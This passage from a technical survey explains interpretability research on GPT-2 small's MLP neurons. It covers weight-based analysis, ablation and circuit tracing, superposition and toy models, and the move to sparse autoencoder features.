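The two factors in the numerator depend on the token's position and identity, given the current token, and one can calculate them from the weights. The denominator is harder to calculate because it depends on every token in the text so far. Gibson's six heads spread their attention over many tokens and don't strongly favor particular ones, so their denominators vary fairly little. He measured them on one "calibration text" and used the same values for all other texts.

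With the denominator fixed, each word in the vocabulary contributes a fixed amount to each neuron, and the neuron's total is a weighted sum of these contributions over the text. Suppose "colour" contributes 3, "whilst" contributes 2 and "gotten" contributes −4. If all positions count equally, a text with "colour" twice, "whilst" three times and "gotten" once has a total of 6 + 6 − 4 = 8 before averaging, so the one American word doesn't cancel out the British ones.

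Neuron 704 of layer 0 gets its highest contributions from tokens such as "favour," "BBC" and "whilst," and its lowest from tokens such as "color," "gotten" and "Texas." Gibson concluded that it fires on Commonwealth English, although it hadn't fired on the calibration text. The method found hundreds of neurons that depend on the surrounding text, including ones for astronomy, religion and computer code.

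Gibson checked the approximation on 1,000 texts from OpenWebText. For the typical neuron, the estimated contribution from the six heads correlated at 0.95 with the true contribution. This correlation tests the arithmetic rather than a written label, and it covers only the six heads' contribution when the current token is "the," so it is not comparable to an explanation score of 0.95. The method was less accurate on texts with an unusual number of common words like "the" and "of." For a neuron that responds to religious text, it consistently underestimated the contribution from the Bible.

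The word lists come from the weights, so they are less vulnerable to the kind of interpretability illusion found in BERT, but a person still has to decide what the words have in common.

The approach works only if every possible input can be listed. In layer 0, an earlier token's vector at a given position can take only 50,257 values. By layer 1, that vector also includes information from the tokens before it. A table covering just pairs of tokens would need about 2.5 billion entries, and the broad attention heads mix in hundreds of tokens. The first layer's MLP neurons have also acted by then, and because of GELU, the contributions of separate tokens can't simply be added up. Gibson leaves deeper layers to future work.

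For a deeper neuron, researchers can run text through the model and measure how much each earlier attention head and MLP block contributes to the neuron's input. Stolfo and colleagues did this for the six entropy neurons in layer 11. The induction heads contributed strongly and directly to only one of them, neuron 2870. Much of the direct input to the other five, including neuron 2378, came from another attention head in layer 11 and from the MLP blocks in layers 8 to 10. A full account of even these relatively well-understood neurons therefore depends on thousands of neurons that nobody has explained.

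## Switching neurons off and tracing circuits

A neuron's weights suggest what it could affect, but even a clear pattern in them may make little difference when the model runs. To measure a neuron's actual effect, researchers change its activation during a prediction and compare the output with the original. These experiments have tied only a few dozen of the 27,648 neurons in GPT-2 small's middle and late layers to a particular effect, not counting some larger sets that researchers removed all at once.

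### What to put in a neuron's place

Replacing a neuron's activation $a$ with some other value $a'$ changes what it adds to the residual stream by

$$(a' - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$$

Zero ablation sets $a'$ to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average activation over some reference text, and activation patching sets it to the neuron's activation on a second prompt.

The effect of switching off a neuron can depend heavily on the value that replaces its activation. Suppose a neuron averages 2.0 on ordinary text, and its activation is 2.1 on a sentence about 1732 but 0.4 on the same sentence about 1701. On the 1732 sentence, zero ablation removes 2.1 times the neuron's output weights. Later layers receive most of that amount on nearly every token and may depend on it. Mean ablation removes only 0.1 times the output weights. Patching in the value from the 1701 sentence removes 1.7 times the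 output weights, which is the part that depends on the year. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small and used averages instead.

Researchers can also choose how far the change spreads. If they recompute all later layers with the new activation, they measure the neuron's total effect. In path patching, they pass the change only along chosen paths, such as the direct path to the logits. *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons* (2026) describes a related test on a neuron's inputs, which replaces all but the highest-ranked inputs with their averages and checks whether the neuron's pre-activation stays the same. This test can identify what drives a neuron, but it doesn't measure the neuron's effect on the output.

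An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because other neurons may have the same effect as the one removed. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the correct token's logit, which is 4 higher than its only rival's, giving the correct token a probability of 98%. Removing one neuron lowers this to 95%, which is easy to overlook, but removing five lowers it to 27%. Later components can also compensate by changing their own output in response to the ablation.

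### Comparing years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, tested GPT-2 small on sentences that stop partway through an end year. In one example, a war lasts "from the year 1732 to the year 17", and the model should complete the year with a number above 32. They scored the model by the total probability it assigned to years after the start year minus the total it assigned to the rest. This score averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences.

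They then ran each sentence with a start year ending in 01, which makes nearly every end year valid. Suppose the real start year is 1732. If patching a component with its activations from the 01 version makes the model predict end years before 1732, the component was carrying information about the start year.

The MLP blocks in layers 8 to 11 do most of the comparison. Seven attention heads in layers 5 to 9 bring the start year to the end of the sentence, where the MLP blocks can use it. The score was still 72.7% when everything outside this circuit received its input from the 01 sentences, but it fell to −36.6% when the circuit received that input and the rest of the model ran normally. The blocks have somewhat different roles. Patching layer 10's direct route to the logits lowered the score by 56%, while patching its route through layer 11 lowered it by 16%. For layer 8, the drops were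 14% for the direct route and 39% for the indirect one, so it works mainly through the later blocks.

Hanna and colleagues patched the direct contribution of each of layer 10's 3,072 neurons separately, and most made almost no difference. None of the important neurons could compare years on its own, because a neuron's output weights fix how much it raises or lowers each end year relative to the others, and its activation only scales that pattern. Several neurons added together don't have this limit.

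For example, suppose neuron A's effects on the end years 20, 40, 60 and 80 are −3, −3, −1 and +3, and neuron B's are 0, +2, +2 and 0. A always has an activation of 1, while B fires more strongly for earlier start years:

| Start year | Activation of A | Activation of B | Effect on 20 | Effect on 40 | Effect on 60 | Effect on 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 2 | −3 | +1 | +3 | +3 |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | −3 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
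| 70 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | −1 | +3 |

In every row, the two neurons together raise the valid years and lower the others. The real neurons are less regular. The fourth most important one raises later years whatever the start year, much like A. The third contributes almost nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 and has a distinct pattern for the rest. The top ten together compare the years imperfectly, and the comparison is sharper with the top 100 or 200.

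This describes what the neurons write, but doesn't explain why they fire as they do. The input to the MLP blocks represents the start years in order, and the neurons seem able to use that order. But when Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions that held it, the model did nearly as well as before. Removing all the year information that a linear method could find in the heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether the neurons contain a memorized table of later years or something more general.

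GPT-2 small also uses this circuit when a sentence gives the year something ended and the model has to predict the year it started, so it wrongly predicts a later year. For the neurons that made no difference, the test measured only their direct effect on the logits, one neuron at a time and on one kind of sentence. A neuron that affects the logits through layer 11, or whose role several others can fill, would have looked unimportant.

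### A circuit told in attention heads

The best-known circuit in GPT-2 small includes no individual neurons. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. In one example, Mary and John go to the store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to". In 99.3% of cases, the model gives the other name ("Mary" in this example) a higher logit than the repeated one. Wang and colleagues traced this behavior to 26 attention heads. Some detect the repeated name, others reduce later heads' attention to it, and a third group copies the other name to the output.

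The circuit of 26 heads kept 87% of the average gap between the two names' logits when the researchers knocked out all the other heads. But every MLP block was still running normally, so this doesn't show that the 26 heads can do the task alone. The researchers focused on heads because only attention can move a name from one position to another.

An appendix shows that this leaves out a large contribution from the MLP blocks. Knocking out any one block had little effect, except for the one in layer 0. But knocking out all the blocks in layers 1 to 11 together changed the average gap from 3.56 to −1.1, so the wrong name now scored higher on average. Those blocks contain 33,792 neurons, and nobody has worked out which of them the task needs.

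The heads had substitutes too. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the three main heads that copy the name, other heads took over, so the gap shrank by only 5%. They suspect dropout during training caused this, since it forces a model to work with parts missing. If so, neurons may well have substitutes too.

More recent work on GPT-2 small still often examines heads and layers but not individual neurons. Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) took this approach to words such as "never" and "doesn't" in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) compared the weights of every possible sender and receiver in the model, including neurons. Removing one community of 30 heads reduced the model's ability to copy repeated text by 94.7%, far more than the sum of the losses from removing its parts separately.

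The same map helps explain why neuron circuits are hard to trace. Of about 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron, only 2,066 have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the earlier neuron's output weights and the later neuron's input weights. Those pairs include at most 4,132 neurons, so at least about 89% of the model's neurons have no such partner in another layer. Most neurons must therefore affect later ones through many weak connections, or act on attention heads or the logits instead.

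### Twenty-seven named neurons in layer 11

Two papers from 2026 try to describe a whole late layer of GPT-2 small. The first, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the model and fitted a linear map that predicts layer 11's MLP output from its input. The map's error on a token measures how much the GELU nonlinearity matters for that token. Balogh then compared how often each neuron fired (had an activation above 0.1) on the 25% of tokens with the smallest errors and on the 5% with the largest.

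Neuron 2123 fired on 0.4% of the first group and 80.7% of the second. Seven other neurons fired on 75–99% of the first group and 16–26% of the second. Balogh calls these seven "consensus" neurons and neuron 2123 an "exception handler," the programming term for code that deals with unusual cases. When all seven fired, neuron 2123 fired on 0.5% of tokens. When none did, it fired on 94.7%, and the MLP's output vector was 2.8 times as long.

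The second paper, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), adds 19 neurons and sorts all 27 into four types. Balogh zeroed the neurons in three of the types and measured the change in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens.

| Type | Neurons | Role according to Balogh | Change in perplexity when zeroed |
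|---|---|---|---|
| Core, including neuron 2123 | 5 | Push predictions toward words such as "the" and "in" | +0.2% |
| Differentiators | 10 | Suppress wrong candidates and repair split words | +1.3% |
| Specialists | 5 | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | −0.3% |
| Consensus | 7 | Each tracks some feature of ordinary text, such as lists or concrete references | Not in this test |

The types add up to 27, which leaves 3,045 neurons. Balogh rounds this to 3,040 and says they are "not individually legible."

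*Darkness Visible* presents the 27 neurons as a short program that begins by checking whether neuron 2123 fires. Balogh states that this program is diagnostic, not causal. It describes which neurons tend to fire together, but the model doesn't use neuron 2123 to choose between two paths. Zeroing the neuron changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and forcing it on had no measurable effect.

The larger ablations also suggest that most of the layer's contribution comes from the neurons that Balogh calls opaque, rather than from the named ones. Zeroing the core, differentiator and specialist neurons together raised perplexity by 2.1%, while zeroing the layer's entire MLP output, in the first paper, raised it by 16.9%. The comparison is rough because the effects of ablations don't simply add together.

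Five of the 27 (neurons 584, 1611, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues found in layer 11. Entropy neurons have large output weights but hardly favor any token directly. This could explain why the core neurons supply 54% of the output's length on exception tokens yet barely affect perplexity. It also casts doubt on the idea that the core neurons all push toward particular words.

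#### Checking the counts

Balogh reports that neuron 2123 and each consensus neuron are 93–98% mutually exclusive, meaning that on 93–98% of the tokens where at least one of the two fires, the other does not. For neuron 2, a consensus neuron, the figure is 95.7%. But neuron 2123 fires on 11.3% of tokens and neuron 2 on 78.3%, so two unrelated neurons with those rates would be about 89% exclusive by chance. The steady fall in neuron 2123's firing rate as more consensus neurons fire is better evidence that they are related, because none of 1,000 random sets of neurons matched it.

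The firing rates are harder to compare between the two papers. *Darkness Visible* counts a neuron as firing when the absolute value of its activation is above 0.1, which raises neuron 2123's rate from 11.3% to 70.9%. Most of the extra tokens probably have slightly negative activations, in the dip of the GELU curve, which few people would count as firing. The paper then defines an exception as an activation above 1.0 and gives the rate of exceptions as 11.3% again, but in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* only 6.2% of tokens have activations above 1.0.

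The changing definitions also make some numbers look contradictory. In one table, differentiators such as neuron 584 fire on at least 35% of exception tokens, while another table gives 8.3% for neuron 584. The 8.3% figure uses the looser definition, so both could be right. Under that definition, most of the 27 neurons fire about as often when neuron 2123 fires as they do in general, so they look less like a coordinated group.

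The papers also disagree about other layers. Balogh first found weaker versions of the pattern in layer 0 and layers 7 to 11, but nothing similar in layers 4 to 6. *Darkness Visible* concludes that only layer 11 has a readable structure. However, the automatic search behind this conclusion also missed the known structure in layer 11. The highest overlap it found there between two neurons' firing was 0.123, although the core neurons reach 0.998, so its failure to find anything in the other layers is weak evidence that they have no such structure.

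The findings also seem to conflict on whether the MLP does harm. When five or more consensus neurons fire, the MLP lowers the average probability of the correct next token, and Balogh suggests skipping it when all seven do. The earlier paper found that removing it in exactly those cases raises perplexity by 10.1%. Both results can be true. Suppose the correct tokens at two positions have probabilities of 80% and 2% with the MLP, and 90% and 1% without it. Removing the MLP raises the average from 41% to 45.5%, but it also raises perplexity from 7.9 to 10.5, because perplexity heavily penalizes very low probabilities. The MLP may therefore be usefully hedging the model's predictions, even when it lowers the average probability of the correct token.

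Hedging might also explain the result of Balogh's test of "knowledge neurons," which earlier work had described as storing facts. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh zeroed the 20 neurons in layer 11 that an attribution method ranked as most influential. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average. Balogh concludes that these neurons route information rather than store it. But about a third of the zeroed neurons were among the 27 named neurons, and removing neurons that lower confidence would also make a correct answer more likely.

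### Neurons for agents and stories

Other researchers have started with a concept and removed all the neurons that seem related to it. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) looked for neurons that track who did what to whom. They trained a small readout on a frozen GPT-2 small to find the answers to questions such as "Who took a walk?" in a sentence. They then identified neurons whose activations varied with the answer's role and zeroed the group associated with agents, the people or things performing an action.

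Zeroing the agent neurons lowered the F1 score on questions about agents by 9.4 points, with a standard deviation of 2.1 over five runs. Zeroing random neurons raised it by 0.1 points. Zeroing neurons associated with time lowered the score on questions about time by only 0.5 points. In GPT-2 Medium, zeroing the agent neurons lowered the score by only 0.8 points.

Removing the agent neurons had a much larger effect than removing random neurons, but the selection method favors neurons whose activations vary a lot, and removing those may do more damage in general. A better control would have been equally variable neurons with no connection to agents. The readout was also trained with the agent neurons intact, so part of the drop may reflect its reliance on them. The experiment doesn't test whether GPT-2 small's text prediction depends on them. In a four-layer model that Griffiths and Musolesi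 trained themselves, agent neurons were concentrated in the first two layers, so many of GPT-2 small's agent neurons may also be in its early layers.

In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) removed a much larger set of 2,534 neurons, 6.9% of the total in GPT-2 small, that were more active on texts that read more like stories. On 394 new texts, removing all of these neurons tended to increase the loss more when the text was rated as more story-like. The correlation was 0.84, compared with −0.04 for random sets of the same size.

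This correlation measures how closely the damage follows the ratings, not how large the damage is. Stories also tend to contain more names, pronouns and past-tense verbs, so many of these neurons may respond to one of those rather than to narrative itself. The researchers limit their causal claims to the set as a whole.

### How many neurons have a tested role

Experiments like these can establish that a neuron, or a group of neurons, matters for one task on the prompts that researchers chose. The same neurons may do something else on the rest of the text where they fire. The following count is a rough estimate for GPT-2 small's middle and late layers:

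| How researchers tested the neurons | Neurons | Share of 27,648 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, with a clear effect: six entropy neurons and the top ten for comparing years | 16 | 0.06% |
| In small groups: the rest of Balogh's core, differentiator and specialist neurons | 15 | 0.05% |
| In one group: agent neurons | At most 180 | 0.7% |
| In one large set: story neurons | About 1,900 | 7% |

The limit of 180 assumes that Griffiths and Musolesi kept to their usual maximum of 20 neurons per layer. The estimate of 1,900 assumes that the story neurons are spread evenly over the layers. The cut-off at ten neurons for comparing years is arbitrary, and other experiments may add a few more neurons. The results from Nandan and colleagues don't count here because they removed universal and non-universal neurons from the retrained copies.

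By a strict standard, about one neuron in 1,700 has a tested role of its own. These neurons and the small groups in the second row are all in layers 10 and 11. None of these experiments identified an individual role for a neuron in layers 3 to 9.

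## Why one neuron responds to unrelated things

Catalogs, written explanations and ablations all work best when a neuron has a single function, but researchers using them have rarely found such neurons in the middle layers of GPT-2 small. One possible explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that the model stores each feature as a pattern across several neurons. Each neuron would then take part in many patterns, and its activation alone wouldn't be enough to identify which one is present.

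### Three features in two dimensions

A language model can lower its loss by recognizing an enormous number of things, including particular people, phrases and file formats. A layer with 3,072 neurons doesn't have enough for each thing to have its own. The things can't all have directions at right angles to each other either, because a 3,072-dimensional space has room for only 3,072 such directions. However, the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

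Using these extra directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others can appear faintly present too. For example, three features, A, B and C, can be stored in two dimensions as arrows of length 1 that point 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). Storing a set of features means adding their arrows. Reading a feature back means taking the dot product of the stored vector with that feature's arrow and applying ReLU, a simpler relative of GELU that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged.

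| Features present | Stored vector | Readings for A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the reading is exact, because the interference is negative and ReLU removes it. When two are present, each is read at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel.

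Whether the triangle is worthwhile depends on how rare the features are. Suppose each is present on 1% of tokens, independently of the others. Two or more coincide on 0.03% of tokens, and the triangle's average squared error is about 0.00015. Giving A and B a dimension each and ignoring C produces an error of 1 whenever C is present, or 0.01 on average, which is 66 times as much. If each feature is present on half of all tokens, the triangle does slightly worse, with an average error of 0.56 against 0.5.

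Interference also makes weights harder to interpret. The −0.5 in the table exists only because A and B share a space, but it looks like a connection through which A suppresses B. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider such connections a central problem for anyone who wants to describe a model's circuits in general and not just explain one prediction.

### From shared directions to polysemantic neurons

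The triangle needs negative numbers, which GPT-2's neurons can barely produce, so an MLP layer would have to use a different code. For example, legal contracts might activate neuron 1, recipes neuron 2, and chess both. A later layer can still tell the three apart. Neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives 1 only for contracts, neuron 2 minus neuron 1 gives 1 only for recipes, and the sum of the two minus 1 gives 1 only for chess. (A contract that contained a recipe would look like chess, but few do.)

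Someone browsing the passages that most strongly activate neuron 1 would find contracts and chess, and would reasonably call the neuron polysemantic. Reading more passages wouldn't reveal a common theme, because there is none. The activation of neuron 2 distinguishes contracts from chess.

Five neurons form ten pairs, so if each of ten features has its own pair, every neuron responds to four features. A real layer with 3,072 neurons has about 4.7 million pairs, so it has room to encode many more features this way.

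### What the toy models showed

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) tested whether training would produce such codes. They invented the features, so they knew what each network had to represent. Each feature was usually 0 and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and some features mattered more to the loss than others. The network had to compress the features into fewer dimensions and then recover them.

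A network with two dimensions for five features stored more of them when they were active less often. When the features were always active, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

The loss shows why ReLU makes the difference. If the features are equally important, only one is present at a time with a value of 1, and there are no biases, the loss is

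$$L = \sum_i \big(1 - \lVert w_i\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

where $w_i$ is the arrow for feature $i$. The first sum penalizes features that the network leaves out, and the second penalizes interference. For the triangle, both are 0. Without ReLU, each of the six ordered pairs would add 0.25, for a total of 1.5, and dropping one feature would be cheaper at 1.

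Other experiments had actual neurons, with a ReLU on each. In one, 40 neurons had to compute the absolute values of 100 features:

| How often each feature was active | What the neurons looked like |
|---|---|
| 30% or more | One feature per neuron |
| 10% | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A small number highly polysemantic, shared by unimportant features |
| 0.1% | All highly polysemantic |

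Between these extremes, many neurons had a large weight for one main feature and small weights for several others. Their strongest activations would nearly all show the main feature, as with the imaginary neuron that reaches 8 on song titles and 4 on pockets.

The toy networks also tended to overlap features that never occurred together. If real networks do the same, a universal neuron need not have a single meaning, because retrained copies could learn the same combination of unrelated features.

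The toy networks can't show how much superposition GPT-2 small has. The amount depends on how many useful features ordinary text contains, how rare they are and how much each one matters, and the researchers chose all three for the toy networks. Redwood Research replicated part of the work and found that the amount of polysemanticity also depended on the activation function. Most of the toy networks used ReLU instead of the GELU that GPT-2 small uses. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition and the mix of clean and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real models, but they are much less confident that the geometry will.

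Mathematics sets only loose limits on how many features a layer can hold. Under a bound from compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, a layer can hold up to about seven times as many features if they are ten times rarer (present in 0.1% of inputs instead of 1%). *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) uses the same theory to seek a firmer basis for what researchers have observed in networks. It also cites an earlier example from the human brain, the well-known "Jennifer Aniston neuron", which responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow too. The two actresses starred together in *Friends*, so this is another case where it is hard to say whether two things are unrelated.

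### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A neuron can be polysemantic even if no features overlap. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each determines the next token.

If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, although it never identifies which feature is present.

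Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This prevented superposition, but the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable. The researchers concluded that next-token training generally favors representing many features ambiguously over representing a few clearly, and turned to dictionary learning, which looks for features in a model that is already trained. GPT-2 small was also trained to predict the next token, so a shortage of neurons may lead both to superposition and to individual neurons that represent several features ambiguously.

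### An activation function that favors single neurons

If features share neurons because sharing lowers the loss, changing the network should change how much they share. The activation function that finally let Elhage and colleagues make progress on early layers, in *Softmax Linear Units*, was an attempt to do this. They called it SoLU:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \times \text{softmax}(x)$$

Softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest values getting most of the total. Multiplying each value by its share lets strong neurons suppress weak ones. For example, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (1, 1, 1, 1) becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A feature spread over many neurons therefore loses most of its strength.

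Team members examined 60 neurons in each model, reading about 20 passages per neuron, without knowing which activation function the model used. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and counted it as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models with 1 to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in a 64-layer model.

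On its own, SoLU made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a normalization step after it restored the performance, but may have brought superposition back. Normalization gives the same output for a vector and for a tenth of that vector, so it can undo the shrinking of spread-out features. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right." Among the weak activations, the researcher found many more unrelated passages after normalization than before it. This check was informal and not blinded.

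The loss and recovery of performance are some evidence that superposition is useful to real language models. The 60% figure is weaker evidence of understanding, because the team became more pessimistic in a later note about judging neurons by the passages that activate them most strongly, especially in a network designed to make strong activations clean. The 35% figure doesn't transfer to GPT-2 small, because the ordinary models in the comparison were Anthropic's own and the figure covers all their layers together.

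### Phrases and contexts in the Pythia models

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* looked for superposition in seven ordinary Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, including Pythia 160M, which has the same dimensions as GPT-2 small. It used sparse probing, which trains a simple classifier to detect a feature from the activations of at most *k* neurons. If one neuron is enough, the feature may have a dedicated neuron, but if the classifier needs several, they may represent the feature jointly.

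The more than 100 features studied included 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors," whose meaning differs from that of the separate words. Many single neurons that seemed to detect one phrase almost perfectly also fired on a huge variety of other phrases when the researchers ran them on more text. Three neurons that responded to "social security" were all polysemantic in this way, but each responded to different other phrases. Adding up their activations separated "social security" from everything else almost perfectly.

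Phrases suit superposition unusually well because a phrase is either present or absent, and two different two-word phrases never end at the same token. By contrast, a feature such as being in French applies to almost every token of a text, occurs alongside many other features, and emerges gradually from many small clues.

The probes did find apparently monosemantic neurons for such contexts, mostly in the middle layers. In Pythia 1B, neuron 3108 of layer 6 fires on "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the word. Switching off a French neuron in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching off a French neuron raised the loss on French text by only 0.2%.

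These neurons may only appear monosemantic, because any of them might also respond to something too rare to show up in the samples. The probes tested only features the researchers had thought of, so they don't measure what share of middle-layer neurons are monosemantic.

### Are early layers really more readable?

The same study concluded that the first quarter of a model's layers uses much more superposition than the rest. In GPT-2 small, that would be layers 0–2, which people usually describe as readable.

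Part of the conflict disappears if "readable" describes what a layer does rather than its individual neurons. Researchers can list words and phrases and check how an early layer represents them, even if each neuron responds to hundreds of them. They have no such list for the middle layers, so even a monosemantic neuron there can be hard to interpret.

The evidence for the first quarter is also indirect. An idealized construction suggests that neurons in superposition should have large input weights and strongly negative biases, which keep them from activating on partial matches such as "social" alone. The researchers found this combination mainly in early layers. But in the retrained copies of GPT-2, universal neurons, which are the most likely to have a single meaning, also have large weights and negative biases. Whether a neuron detects one rare thing or many, it must stay inactive most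 of the time, so large weights and negative biases aren't reliable evidence of superposition.

Voita and colleagues suggested the opposite trend for OPT, with more mixing in later layers. Elhage and colleagues use rare features to explain both why later layers of an image model have more polysemantic neurons and why the first MLP layer of a language model is so polysemantic. Both explanations could be right, but without a separate measure of how rare each layer's features are, their toy-model theory doesn't predict which layers of GPT-2 small should be most polysemantic.

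### A language model built to have clean neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) took a more drastic approach than SoLU in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on simple children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer, and let only the eight most active neurons in a layer fire on any token. The others output exactly 0, and no later normalization makes their outputs nonzero.

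In the interpretability test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 100 randomly chosen neurons based on the passages that activated the neuron most strongly. It then used the description to predict which of 20 new passages activated the neuron. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |
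| Ordinary model with the same loss | 1,024 | None | 0.605 |
| Ordinary model with the same width | 8,192 | None | 0.667 |

Extra width alone helped only a little, so most of the gain came from the limit. These scores are shares of correct answers, whereas explanation scores are correlations, so 0.866 is much easier to reach here.

The cost is size or accuracy. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons per layer to reach the same loss as an ordinary one, and an ordinary model of equal width predicts better. Across 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues found that loss was roughly proportional to

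$$M^{-0.038}\,K^{-0.015}$$

where $M$ is the layer's width relative to the residual stream and $K$ is the number of neurons allowed to fire. Cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same.

The limit also made predictions easier to trace. In a sentence about a hungry boy looking for something to eat, 11 neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, comparing two years involves a hundred or more neurons in layer 10 alone.

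#### Squeezing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

In the experiment most relevant to GPT-2 small, Korznikov and colleagues started with one clean layer of the sparse model. They trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons and no limit to produce the same outputs from the same inputs. It reproduced the outputs fairly accurately, with an error of about 8% of their variance.

They then measured how active each new neuron was, on average, when each original neuron fired. About 20 new neurons accounted for 80% of the response to a typical original neuron, while about 150 original neurons accounted for 80% of a typical new neuron's response. One new neuron combined four original neurons with nothing obvious in common. The first fired on "own" and promoted body parts, the second fired on "they" and promoted verbs, the third fired on "together" and promoted "again" or "in," and the fourth fired on "upon"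 and promoted expressions of time.

The new neurons' weights were also partly a blend of the old neurons' weights. The cosine similarity between a new neuron's actual weights and the weighted average of its sources' weights was typically about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the sources.

The figure of 150 may be too high. Up to eight original neurons fire on each token, and the averages don't separate their effects, so part of the true source's effect is attributed to neurons that often fire alongside it. The same problem affects the finding that neurons that fire together map to similar sets of new neurons. That finding would otherwise seem to contradict the toy networks, which tend to keep features that occur together apart.

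Even with a smaller number, the experiment shows that compressing features learned from real text is enough to produce polysemantic neurons. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small's neurons arose this way, because GPT-2 small learned directly from text, while the new layer had a clean, wider layer to imitate. According to the superposition hypothesis, the result is similar, as if GPT-2 small were approximating a larger sparse network that never existed. The stories also have a narrow vocabulary and simple plots, so neurons may look cleaner on them than on WebText.

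### What this establishes about GPT-2 small

In GPT-2 small, Neuronpedia users found neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated patterns, and Hanna and colleagues found that the model's comparison of years makes sense only as a sum over many neurons. Neither result requires superposition. A layer could have fewer features than neurons and still spread each feature over many neurons, and the apparently unrelated patterns could share a single property that nobody has named.

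These causes are inferred from other models, but GPT-2 small meets the conditions for them. It has a nonlinearity that can suppress weak interference, and it was trained to predict the next token in text full of rare names and phrases. Pythia 160M is the most similar model with direct evidence, but its first MLP layer receives only the current token, while GPT-2 small's also receives information from earlier tokens. Phrase detection could therefore begin a layer sooner in GPT-2 small.

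*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* sets a demanding standard for proof, which is to identify more features than there are neurons. One layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 MLP neurons, so this would require at least 3,073 distinct features, none of them just a combination of the others.

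## Learned features in place of neurons

If a layer of GPT-2 small represents more features than it has neurons, a list with one entry per neuron cannot cover them all. Around 2023, most researchers switched from such lists to features learned by a second network.

### Why work on single neurons stalled

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives three reasons for the move from neurons to learned features. Single neurons fire on unrelated inputs, and automated explanations often fit them badly. Models seem to represent things differently from layer to layer. Some tasks, such as recalling a fact, seem to involve many neurons at once.

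The toy models of superposition came out in 2022, and the next year OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons scored 0.15 on average, roughly what the theory would lead one to expect. Without the theory, the low scores might only have prompted a search for better explainers. But if superposition was the cause, a better explainer wouldn't help much, because most neurons would have no short description to find. Cammarata describes this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in order to reject it. On this view, a network could combine unrelated things in the same neuron in many almost equally good ways, so knowing which things share a neuron would reveal almost nothing.

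Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) then gave researchers learned features to study instead of neurons. Bricken and colleagues published their results in October 2023. OpenAI, which had published its neuron explanations earlier that year, released SAEs for GPT-2 small in December. Neuronpedia moved to SAE features soon afterwards.

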